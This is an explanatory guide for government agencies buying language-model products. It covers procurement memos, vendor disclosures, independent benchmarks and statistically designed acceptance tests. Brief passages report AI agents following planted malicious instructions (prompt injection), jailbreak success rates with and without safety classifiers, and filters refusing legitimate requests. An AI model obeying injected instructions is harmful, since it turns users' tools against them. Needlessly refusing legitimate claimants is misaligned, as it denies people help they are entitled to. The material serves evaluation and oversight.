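US agencies now have to ask for these documents under OMB's M-26-04, which applies to the language models they buy, including those inside other software. It does not apply to national security systems, or to AI that a contractor merely chooses to use for its own administration. Agencies need not apply it to models they get under a free open-source license, but they should still check them. In each solicitation for a language model, an agency must request:

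- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones
- model, system or data cards, which often summarize training, risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the memo's principles of truthfulness and neutrality, which can be as simple as an inbox

The acceptable use policy could rule out buying the claims system, because a developer might forbid customers to automate decisions about benefits. The cards are less certain to help, because OMB describes what they often include without setting any required contents, and it notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds.

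An agency that needs more can ask for what the memo calls enhanced transparency, which OMB suggests public-facing models may warrant. The agency can ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, and what standing instructions the model has for incomplete or contradictory information. It can ask which outputs the filters block, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether any training took place abroad. It can also ask for features that make the model cite its sources.

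The memo also lists benchmark scores that compare honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. "What is the earnings limit for a single parent?" is straightforward if the handbook lists one limit. "Can I work?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the benefit and the hours. Suppose a model gets 96 percent of straightforward questions right and 70 percent of ambiguous ones (these figures are invented). The agency could then require the chatbot to ask a follow-up question before it answers an ambiguous one.

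M-26-04 calls for scores but sets no passing level, so a vendor that reports 70 percent complies as fully as one that reports 95 percent. An agency can use the disclosures to rank bids only if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors.

OMB advises agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment. This supports termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The agency can use this against a vendor that withholds a promised card, but it can act on a poor score reported in a card only if the contract also sets a minimum.

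Where practical, agencies should not force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The benefits agency can measure accuracy without the weights, so it loses little by not having them. It would lose much more if a vendor also treated its test questions and grading rules as sensitive.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Many contracts will run past that date, so an agency should write the duties out in full rather than only refer to the memo.

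### The Department of Energy's version

The Department of Energy implemented M-26-04 through an acquisition letter dated May 8, 2026, which contains a contract clause and instructions to contracting officers on what to put in solicitations. The letter applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function but, for now, excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

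The letter goes further than OMB's memo by calling for "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations. It gives no figures, so the office that needs the system still has to work them out. Systems must also pass validation tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before they go into use.

The clause itself is weaker on accuracy. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. If those processes were reasonable, a chatbot could be wrong a fifth of the time without the contractor breaching the warranty. If the government reports repeated or systemic errors, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures within an agreed period at no extra cost. The parties would need a separate accuracy threshold to define how many errors are too many.

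The clause puts much of OMB's enhanced list into every covered contract, including accuracy benchmarks in areas relevant to the government's use. However, the contractor has to provide most of this information only on request, so an officer who doesn't ask may never see it. The contractor must also verify each year that the system still complies, but models can change several times in a year. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The department can set a shorter interval, and requiring verification after each change of model would be sensible.

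### Fact sheets and certifications

State and local governments often have fewer specialists, and some have pooled their efforts. The GovAI Coalition, which began in 2023 and now includes more than 600 public-sector organizations, created an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. Completing it has in practice become a first step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, but its reviewers mainly check that the sheets are complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

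For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies to find out what buyers learn from these sheets. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

Vendors did best at describing what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score. More than half (21) gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public test set.

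One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Without grading rules like those behind GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent, a buyer can't tell what counted as accurate. If the figure came from 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 78 to 97 percent, and if it came from 500, from 87 to 92 percent. These ranges assume that the test questions resembled the buyer's and that the vendor included any that its system declined to answer.

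The interviews help explain the thin answers. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, and they worried that competitors could read it in the registry or get it through a public records request. One vendor said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." Some officials had little interest in technical detail, and people on both sides accepted that agencies might not have the expertise to interpret it.

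These sheets are a poor guide to what vendors will disclose in confidence. They are voluntary and largely public, and the researchers did not compare them with answers in closed bids. A buyer with a contract to offer may get much more information. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, followed by pilots, audits or tests. When asked about poor operating conditions, a vendor in their example replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". The benefits agency could describe its use case and ask again.

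In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing California officials to recommend certifications in which AI vendors attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil-rights violations. A formal attestation is harder to disown than a vague answer on a fact sheet. But a vendor could have all of these safeguards and still sell a chatbot that often gets the earnings limit wrong.

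### Who chooses the tests

In the *Lawfare* article *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, some of which the industry created. Hickok also argues that a card can become a formality without a required level of detail. xAI published no system card when it first released Grok 4. In a later card, the company acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it.

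A vendor can mislead a buyer without falsifying anything, by publishing only its best test result. Suppose a product is right 85 percent of the time, and the vendor tests it on ten sets of 100 equally hard questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, and the best of the ten will be about 90 percent on average. A buyer who sees only that score will expect 10 errors per 100 answers and get 15. A buyer can prevent this by naming the test before bids arrive, or by requiring each bidder to list every relevant test it ran, with all the results.

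Some of Hickok's criticisms apply more to the memo's minimum list than to its enhanced one, under which agencies can ask about training and bias-testing methods. Hickok also objects that user feedback goes to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for staff to report bad outputs, but claimants could still report them only to the vendor.

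The main reply to the objection is that some of the information is available only from developers. An outsider can't see what a developer put into the training data, which instructions it gave the model, or what it found and fixed before release. An agency that refused all self-reported evidence would not have these facts.

The agency has good reason to ask the developer about training and changes to the model. It can treat the vendor's accuracy figures as claims to test, because the agency or an outside tester can directly measure how often the product answers benefits questions correctly.

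### When the seller did not build the model

Integrators often can't answer questions meant for developers. The integrators Kuehnert and colleagues studied frequently had no access to the original training data, its licensing terms or the model's internal workings. Some used the FactSheet to state where their responsibility ended, noting that performance depends heavily on the customer's data and instructions. Several people suggested adding standard entries for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". Vendors would then not have to guess, but the entries could include only what the developer had already published.

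The integrator knows which model and settings it uses, what instructions and filters it has added, and how the finished product performed in its own tests. OMB lets agencies ask about the added controls as part of enhanced transparency. The Department of Energy's clause requires a contractor to disclose any modifications or extra training and, on request, to report how they are likely to affect the model's behaviour.

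The agency therefore needs both the developer's card for the exact model and the integrator's results for the product. The card alone can badly overstate the product's performance, because at best it helps the agency estimate how accurately the model reads a page, not how often the search finds the right one. If the search finds the right handbook page for 90 percent of questions, and the model reads that page correctly 97 percent of the time, claimants will get correct answers to only about 87 percent of their questions, apart from lucky guesses.

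Even with both sets, the agency will lack some information. The integrator may not know whether the developer trained the model on the questions in the integrator's test, or how a new snapshot differs from the last one. If the agency presses harder for answers, the integrator may give assurances it has no basis for. The agency can buy directly from the developer, as the Treasury preferred to do, but it would then have to build and run the rest of the service itself or hire someone to do so. Otherwise it has to do without the missing information and test the finished product more thoroughly.

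## What independent evaluations can show

Outside evaluators have already tested many of the models that vendors build on, and most of the scores are free to read. Before using a score, the benefits agency has to find out who paid for the test and how closely the tested system resembles the product the vendor is offering.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Commercial testers cover the most models. Artificial Analysis, which measured how often models guess, also compares price and speed, and it usually tests a leading model within 24 hours of release. It sells subscriptions, advice and custom benchmarking. Its policy, published in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, bars providers from paying for results, changes of method or a listing, though they may still buy its other services. Its backers, named in *The benchmark of AI*, include Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's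 board, and Nat Friedman, who joined Meta's AI division in 2025. These ties are a reason to look for a second source, although they are not evidence of biased scores.

Vals AI writes tests with experts in fields such as law, finance and health care. For most tests, it publishes one set of questions, licenses a second to companies for internal checks, and keeps a third private to produce its published scores. The private questions are hard to leak, but a developer with a license could still tune a model to the test without seeing them, because Vals AI provides statistical evidence that results on the licensed set track those on the private one.

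Some evaluators earn money from the companies they rate. LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* put these sales at an annual rate of over $30 million less than four months after the service launched. *Investing in Vals*, by the Vals AI investor a16z, compares independent AI testing to the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than a16z intends, because bond issuers pay for those ratings, and both agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

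Research groups are funded differently but also depend on developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one index. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 held-out questions. *What is Epoch* acknowledges that this has reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

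METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its funds come from donors, the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. Most of its work has little bearing on a benefits chatbot, but one experiment is relevant to any buyer who plans to rely on staff opinion. In that experiment, run in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

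The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that evaluate AI models, mainly for security risks such as cyberattacks. Developers give them access through voluntary agreements, sometimes before a model is released. Some of their results are useful to ordinary buyers. For example, CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them.

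CAISI also uses tests from other organizations. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* describes an arrangement, announced in July 2026, for the company to supply CAISI with benchmarks and data for evaluating models before and after release. If a CAISI result and a Vals AI score are based on the same questions, a buyer should count them as one piece of evidence.

### How the tested system differs from the product

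The outside test that best matches the agency's chatbot is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-aid program. It has 459 question scenarios, and the published scores come from a random 230 of them. For each question, SNAP experts validated a list of about seven things a good answer should contain. One AI model plays the claimant, and another grades the answers against the list.

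In June 2026, Vals AI tested 12 models in four ways to measure how much the software around a model affects its results. With a single reply and no tools, the models met 28.2 percent of the criteria on average. The average rose to 32.7 percent with web search, 52.7 percent when the models could ask the claimant follow-up questions, and 58.4 percent with both. The ranking also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first with neither to seventh with both, while MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh to second. An integrator's product would search the agency's own handbooks, so its results could differ from these.

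These percentages measure the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 5 led the October leaderboard with 76.93 percent. If it met each of seven criteria independently 77 percent of the time, only 16 percent of its answers would meet all seven. Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the true share is likely to be higher. Even Vals AI blurred the distinction in June, when it described a score of 71.7 percent as the share of questions answered correctly. The scores also depend on an imperfect grader, which agreed with the experts on 80.6 percent of 124 criteria and, when it disagreed, was more often too strict than too lenient.

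Testing a model at a high effort setting can produce a score that no usable product would match. Opus 5 spent an average of 30 minutes on each SNAP question. Even if that time were spread over several replies, each would take far longer than the 10.7 seconds users wait for GOV.UK Chat. The agency would have to run the model at a lower effort setting, which might reduce the model's accuracy, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the audit tasks.

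Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs from public software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the bug reports and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76 percent for projects in the benchmark and 53 percent for projects outside it. Some of the difference may come from easier bug reports, but a model that can name the right file without seeing the code was probably trained on data from that project. Its score would overstate how well it handles a buyer's private code.

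Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often ask developers to switch safeguards off to see what the model could do without them. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, 86 percent of a set of attempts to extract forbidden information succeeded without its filters, called constitutional classifiers, and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. A buyer who read only the first figure would think the product far less safe than it was. Filters can also block legitimate requests. A benefits chatbot with a fraud filter, for example, might refuse to help someone wrongly accused of fraud, so a score measured without the filter may overstate how many claimants get an answer.

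The last difference is the task itself. Vals AI ranked GPT-6 Sol second on its cybersecurity tests, with a score of 78 percent, but the model came 40th of 50 on the SNAP questions, with 57 percent. An agency that needed a model for SNAP questions and took the cybersecurity score as a sign of general ability would have shortlisted one of the weaker models.

### What a public-sector test should include

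*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria for tests of AI agents from research on public administration. A useful test should consist of meaningful tasks linked into a process, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. The tasks should be realistic and either occur in government or be subject to similar legal demands. The results should include cost and fairness as well as accuracy.

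The demand that tests cover the whole process comes from past failures. Researchers studying the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the work before and after it. If the claims system were tested only on making decisions from complete files, the test would miss errors in gathering the evidence.

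Rystrøm and colleagues collected about 1,300 papers and used a language model to check them against these criteria. They found no benchmark that met all the criteria. Among the benchmarks they analysed, 20.7 percent reported cost, 1.9 percent reported fairness, and 77.6 percent reported neither. Only one reported both. Eight tested a linked process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts and logistics.

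The exact counts are uncertain because, in a sample of 54 papers labelled by both people and the model, agreement on whether a test followed a process was poor. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model was generally more lenient than the people, which would strengthen their negative finding. But it was stricter about public-sector relevance, accepting 15 percent of papers where people accepted 24 percent, so it may have missed a few relevant tests. The shortage of fairness results is so large that a few mistakes would hardly change it.

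Some governments do test their AI systems, even though few suitable benchmarks exist. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes careful evaluations by public bodies, but notes that they have no common format or public repository. One state's evaluation of a SNAP chatbot is therefore little help to the next state that wants to buy one.

### How rankings change with task and language

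Two European public bodies have built tests in their own languages. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 models for one of them, Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and digital-security company. It used nine German-language datasets to test how well models summarize, answer questions and extract topics from documents. It also measured energy use, the openness of developers, and how models write about German constitutional values. Many of the models were already old when it was published, so the results are more useful for studying how rankings vary than for choosing a model today.

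A different model led each of the three tasks. Some of the largest changes of rank were:

| Model | High position | Low position |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1st on two sets of summaries | 27th on summaries of Swiss court decisions |
| Qwen3 4B | 1st on questions about short administrative texts | 20th on questions about long legal texts |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 1st on question answering overall | 28th on topic extraction |

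The reason for a low rank matters to a buyer. Mistral Large 2.1 produced topic lists 21 times longer than requested, which an integrator might fix with a better instruction or a length limit. Qwen3 4B made mistakes when finding information in long legal documents. Those mistakes are harder to correct and would be serious in a system that reads benefit claims.

Many small differences in rank mean little. In question answering, 16 of the 39 models were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Dalerci and colleagues tested 15 models and found that rewording the prompt moved them by up to seven places, although the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

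In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. They chose what to measure after consulting nine of the city's experts, 18 people involved in selecting models, and 429 users of its internal chatbot. They report results on six measures: factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. They also tested the models on writing summaries and rewriting official letters in plainer Dutch.

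GPT-5 had the highest factual accuracy (0.76) and the lowest honesty (0.14). Honesty means the share of 530 prompts in which the model acknowledged that it could not or should not answer, for example because the question contained a false premise. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Samson and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level, so GPT-5 might do better at the settings a buyer would use. In the Artificial Analysis results, too, more accurate models were not always more willing to decline.

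The Dutch results also show why a buyer shouldn't reject a specialized model on general knowledge alone. GEITje 7B Ultra, a small model adapted for Dutch, was in the lowest of five bands for factual accuracy but was the only model in the top band for simplifying text. An agency that wanted clearer letters and had officers to check the facts could reasonably shortlist it.

Language alone can disqualify a model. EuroLLM 1.7B was built for European languages, yet only 46 percent of its output in the German summary test was in German. An English leaderboard would not show this. For stronger models, the effect of language is harder to isolate because neither study repeated its tasks in English. The Swiss model Apertus 70B came third in German question answering, ahead of GPT-4o, but was two bands below GPT-4o for factual accuracy in Dutch. This difference is probably due more to the tasks than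 to the language, since the German test supplied a text to read, while the Dutch one tested what the model remembered. Amsterdam also appears to have used a compressed version of Apertus, which may have lowered its score.

Translating a test doesn't necessarily make it relevant to local users. Amsterdam's accuracy questions are machine translations of English ones. Dalerci and colleagues point out that translating a question about US civics into German makes it no more relevant to a German official.

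### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many did not clearly define the ability they tested, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests when comparing models. A buyer may therefore be unable to tell what a score represents or whether the gap between two products is due to chance.

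The public-sector tests have such problems too. Dalerci and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini to grade how faithfully answers followed a supplied text. It marked some answers unfaithful even though they matched the reference answer exactly, because the text did not state the connection outright. When three models graded the same answers, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67. A developer could improve its score on this measure by making its model copy the source's wording, which would not help a claimant who needs plain language.

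Amsterdam's honesty test has a different limitation. Some of its prompts ask for information that may be newer than the model's training data, and the model is supposed to acknowledge this. But a chatbot that can search the current handbook should often answer such questions, so the test may be misleading for the product even if it is valid for the model alone.

Supporters of common tests may reply that a buyer can eliminate weak products without a perfect measure, and the German results support this. Dalerci and colleagues found that rankings based only on public datasets correlated closely with rankings that also included their own government material, at 0.91 for summaries and 0.88 for question answering (1 would be a perfect match). Vals AI also found that the weakest models it tested tended to struggle with the same stages of a SNAP case as the strongest, but more severely.

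A test can still be useful for screening after it stops separating the leading models. a16z reports that Vals AI replaced a corporate finance test in May because it no longer distinguished models well enough. But a buyer who needs basic competence can reject a product that fails a test most others pass, provided the questions haven't leaked.

The reply does much less to justify choosing from the top of a leaderboard. When Dalerci and colleagues added their government material, 31 percent of models moved at least five places in the rankings for summaries, and 41 percent did for question answering. Only seven of the top ten models on the public data stayed in the top ten for summaries, and only six did for question answering. Some of this movement is noise, since one of the added datasets had just 40 examples. Still, a buyer who considered only the public top ten would have excluded three or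 four models that did well on work closer to its own.

Screening models without the software around them can also exclude good products. Claude Haiku 4.5 met 15 percent of the SNAP criteria without tools, the lowest score of the 12 models, so a minimum score at that stage would have rejected it. But it met 54 percent with search and follow-up questions, which was the largest gain of any model and higher than the 35 percent Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without them.

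### Making a shortlist

Samson and colleagues recommend their own results for shortlisting, followed by tests on the buyer's task. They had learned from interviews that even technical staff struggled to interpret leaderboards, and that raw scores tempted people to pick whichever model came first. A buyer can reduce that temptation by settling its method before looking at the rankings:

1. Describe the task, the language, the documents the system will use and the errors that matter most. For the chatbot, this might be plain answers from current handbooks, with few wrong statements about eligibility.
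2. Find two or three outside tests that resemble this work. Record who paid for each, who could see the questions, when the test took place, and what the score counts.
3. Ask each bidder for the exact model, effort setting, search tools and safeguards in its product. If these differ from the tested system, treat the score as a rough indication only. If the evaluator doesn't disclose its settings, don't use the score to reject anyone.
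4. Set a low cut-off and treat scores with overlapping margins of error as ties. Reject a product only if it falls clearly below the cut-off on the relevant tests, and let the bidder respond with results for the complete product.
5. Choose among the remaining products on price, speed, security and fairness. Where an evaluator hasn't measured one of these, record it as unknown and add it to the agency's own test.
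6. Keep enough bidders to allow for mistakes in the ranking, including at least one cheaper product if any qualifies.
7. Give outside scores no weight when deciding whether to accept the system.

On the October SNAP leaderboard, 32 of the 50 models would meet a 60 percent cut-off. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash cost 3 cents and scored nine points lower. The cheaper model might deserve a trial if it met the agency's security rules. Both took more than 20 minutes per question, so the agency would have to ask bidders for a faster configuration and test it.

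The agency can learn whether a chatbot meets its minimum requirement only by testing it with the agency's handbooks and its own claimants' questions. Even the highest score on this leaderboard would not justify accepting a chatbot. All the scores fall short of 95 percent, but that would not justify rejecting every chatbot, because the handbooks could supply local rules that the tested models had no way to find.

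## The buyer's own test before award

Reporters found serious errors in New York City's chatbot for business owners, part of the MyCity program, about half a year after the city released the chatbot. Its answers included false claims that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) that the city left it online. The city later added disclaimers and improved some answers.

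In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business advice to government services in general. Nine months later it was still in beta testing and not consistently accurate, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors also found no evidence that a contractor had delivered the MyCity plans that the city had paid it $2.5 million for. The technology office disputed the findings on project management and contracts. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by February 4 the city had taken it down.

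The published examples don't give an error rate, because reporters write about the failures. But each of these questions has a definite legal answer, so officials could have written down the answers and checked the chatbot's replies against them before launch. If a chatbot gets only one question in 20 wrong, a test of 100 randomly chosen questions still has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one error.

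### What M-25-22 requires

Vought's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to test proposed systems before award, as far as practicable. The requirement applies to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but not to national security systems or common products that include some AI, such as word processors. The memo also encourages agencies to ask for realistic demonstrations earlier, during market research. It doesn't specify how many test cases to use, who should grade them or what score is enough.

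The memo is more detailed about testing during the contract. The agency must then use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must monitor them closely and, if practicable, require enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results.

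The benefits agency would be wise to apply the same rules before award, when it can still drop a bidder that refuses access. Dropping a contractor later is slow and expensive.

Published guidance gives more help with running a test than with building one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST issued AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and does not appear to have finalized it. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives more help with building a test, with a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's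 own goals, but it was also a draft, open for comment until October.

### Choosing cases and writing the answers

For the claims system, the agency could take a random sample of 400 claims from the last few months, with their original documents. It should replace names and account numbers but leave crooked scans and missing pages as they are.

The claims that officers would pick as typical or difficult may not be the ones that are difficult for a model. NIST statisticians tested 22 models on three benchmarks for *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). On the benchmark of advanced science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

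If disability claims are 5 percent of the work, a random sample of 400 cases will include only about 20 of them, too few to judge how well the system handles them. The agency can add 80 more disability claims and report the results for them separately, while still giving them a 5 percent weight in the overall score. For the chatbot, which has no past conversations to sample, the agency can take questions from call-centre records and searches on its website.

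The original decisions are not good enough to serve as reference answers. If people got 3 percent of the 400 wrong, as in the earlier example, a perfect system would appear to make about 12 errors. Two officers should therefore decide each claim again independently, with a third settling disagreements. They should do this before seeing any drafts, because a fluent draft might persuade them. If the rules allow two decisions on a claim, the reference answer should accept both, because deleting such claims would make the test easier than the job.

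### Keeping the cases from the vendor

Vendors need some examples to set up their products. The agency can give every bidder the same 50 practice claims with answers and hold back the 400 test claims. If a product gets 98 percent of the practice claims right but only 85 percent of the hidden ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the practice claims. Leaked questions can inflate public benchmark scores in the same way.

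Hiding the claims is harder when the vendor hosts the product, because the test sends the claims to the vendor's servers. The agency can have the product installed on its own network, an option that Vought's memo tells agencies to consider. Otherwise, before the test, it needs the vendor's written agreement not to read, keep or train on the claims. In either case, it should use new claims for the next purchase.

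An existing supplier may have an unfair advantage. If one bidder already scans the agency's mail, it may have seen both the claims and the decisions, so the sample should come from claims it did not handle.

### Fixing the pass rule

The agency should put the pass rule in the solicitation, before it has any results. Suppose it wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 7 percent of drafts are wrong. With 400 claims, it can accept a product only if at most 19 drafts, or 4.75 percent, are wrong.

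| True error rate | Chance of 19 or fewer errors in 400 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98% |
| 4% | 82% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 7% | 4% |

A product that is wrong 5 percent of the time meets the 7 percent limit but will fail about half of such tests, so its vendor could reasonably complain. The agency could instead accept up to 28 errors, which is 7 percent of 400, but then a product that is wrong 8 percent of the time would pass about a quarter of the tests. The choice of rule determines whether vendors or claimants bear more of the risk of a mistaken test result, and the stricter rule is easier to defend for benefit decisions.

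The rule should also count a missing draft or a timeout as an error. Severe errors need their own limit, although showing that they are rare takes a much larger sample. The solicitation should state whether a bidder that fails can try again on new claims. With two attempts, a product that is wrong 7 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of passing, double its chance with one attempt.

### Testing what the vendor will deliver

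A demonstration is a poor substitute for a test when the vendor chooses the examples. The agency should send all 400 claims to the configuration the vendor proposes to deliver, with the same model version, effort setting, search tools, filters and permissions. It should record this configuration and forbid changes until the test ends. If the vendor's engineers fix a fault halfway through, the agency will have only partial results for each of two versions of the product.

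The test should also run at a realistic pace. A product that handles claims well one at a time may slow down or drop some when 200 caseworkers log in at nine o'clock. The agency should confirm that nobody at the vendor corrects drafts before returning them, unless the vendor sells those corrections as part of the service.

If the vendor runs the test, the agency should ask for every draft and the settings that produced it, along with the score. It can then choose 40 claims at random, run them itself and have its officers grade both sets of drafts. Some wording will change between runs, but if the officers find many more errors in the new drafts, or disagree with the vendor's grades, the agency should repeat the whole test.

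### Grading by officers and by another model

Officers should grade each draft against the reference answer without knowing which product wrote it. At ten minutes a draft, grading 400 drafts from each of three bidders takes 200 hours. Measures of text similarity can't replace this grading, so the usual way to save time is to have another language model grade the drafts. But that model can misread a benefits rule just as the product can.

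Model graders are improving, but a buyer can't assume that they match experts in its field. RAND, a research organization, describes existing grading methods as biased, not very robust and inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. In Vals AI's food-aid test, the grader and the experts agreed on about four in five criteria.

An overall agreement figure can mislead when most drafts are right. In an invented example, officers find that 16 of 400 drafts are wrong. A model grader catches 12 of those 16 but also fails 15 of the 384 right drafts, so it agrees with the officers 95 percent of the time. A grader that passed every draft would catch none of the wrong ones, but it would agree with the officers 96 percent of the time.

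The first grader would report 27 errors. With a limit of 19, the agency would reject a product that deserved to pass.

The agency therefore needs two figures for a model grader: the share of wrong drafts it catches, s, and the share of right drafts it fails by mistake, f. If it fails a share q of all drafts, the estimated share that are really wrong is

(q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 6.75 percent, s is 75 percent and f is 3.9 percent, so the formula gives the correct answer of 4 percent. If the agency had instead estimated f at 2 percent, the formula would have given 6.5 percent. The correction is useful for a rough estimate over thousands of drafts, but it's too sensitive to errors in f to decide a close acceptance test.

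Measuring s also takes some work, since a random sample contains few wrong drafts. Officers can add 50 drafts with planted errors of the kinds that matter most. If the grader catches 40 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent, and real errors may be harder to spot. The agency should repeat the check whenever the grader's model or instructions change, and avoid a grader built on the same model as one of the bids, because the two may make the same misreadings.

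Officers also make mistakes, so two of them should grade the same 50 drafts independently before the main test. If they disagree on ten, the grading instructions need more work, and the agency can't treat a model grader's failure to match both officers as a fault in the model.

With 400 claims, it is best to have officers grade every draft. A model grader is more useful for trying out the test beforehand, and for choosing which drafts officers read when there are too many to check them all.

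### Comparing two products on the same cases

Suppose products A and B both pass, and the solicitation ranks passing bids by a stricter standard, the share of drafts a caseworker could send unchanged. That share is 300 of 400 for A and 284 of 400 for B.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 270 | 30 |
| A wrong | 14 | 86 |

The products had the same result on 356 claims, so only the other 44 help to separate them. A's lead is (30 − 14) / 400, or 4 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is

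1.96 × √(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 400) / 400

which is 3.2 points. A's true lead is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

If the agency had given each product a different set of 400 claims, the same scores would have had a margin of error of 6.1 points, because one product might have received easier claims. The plausible range would have run from B leading by 2 points to A leading by 10. The agency would have needed about 1,450 claims for each product to match the precision of the shared 400.

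This paired design helps because the two products tend to fail on the same claims. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would help little but have no downside, and the agency would still need only one set of reference answers.

The result depends heavily on how officers graded the 44 claims. If regrading showed that A was wrong on five of its 30, its lead would shrink to 2.75 points and the plausible range would include zero. A second officer should therefore regrade the 44, mixed with other claims so the officer can't tell which ones affect the ranking.

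Keller and colleagues distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. Some pairs of models in their tests differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The agency needs generalized accuracy because it won't process these 400 claims again, and the margin of error above is the right one if the claims are a random sample. Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This model can give narrower margins but requires more assumptions, and it might be worthwhile for a large agency with a statistician and several close bids.

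The agency still has to compare A's lead with the difference in price. At 10,000 claims a month and $5 of staff time per correction, the lead is worth about $2,000 a month, and plausibly from $400 to $3,600. A is probably the better purchase if it costs $300 a month more than B, but not if it costs $5,000 more.

Testing more bidders raises the chance of a misleading gap in scores. If five products are equally good, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one pair will appear to differ at the 95 percent confidence level. An agency with that many bids should require stronger evidence before it treats a small lead as real.

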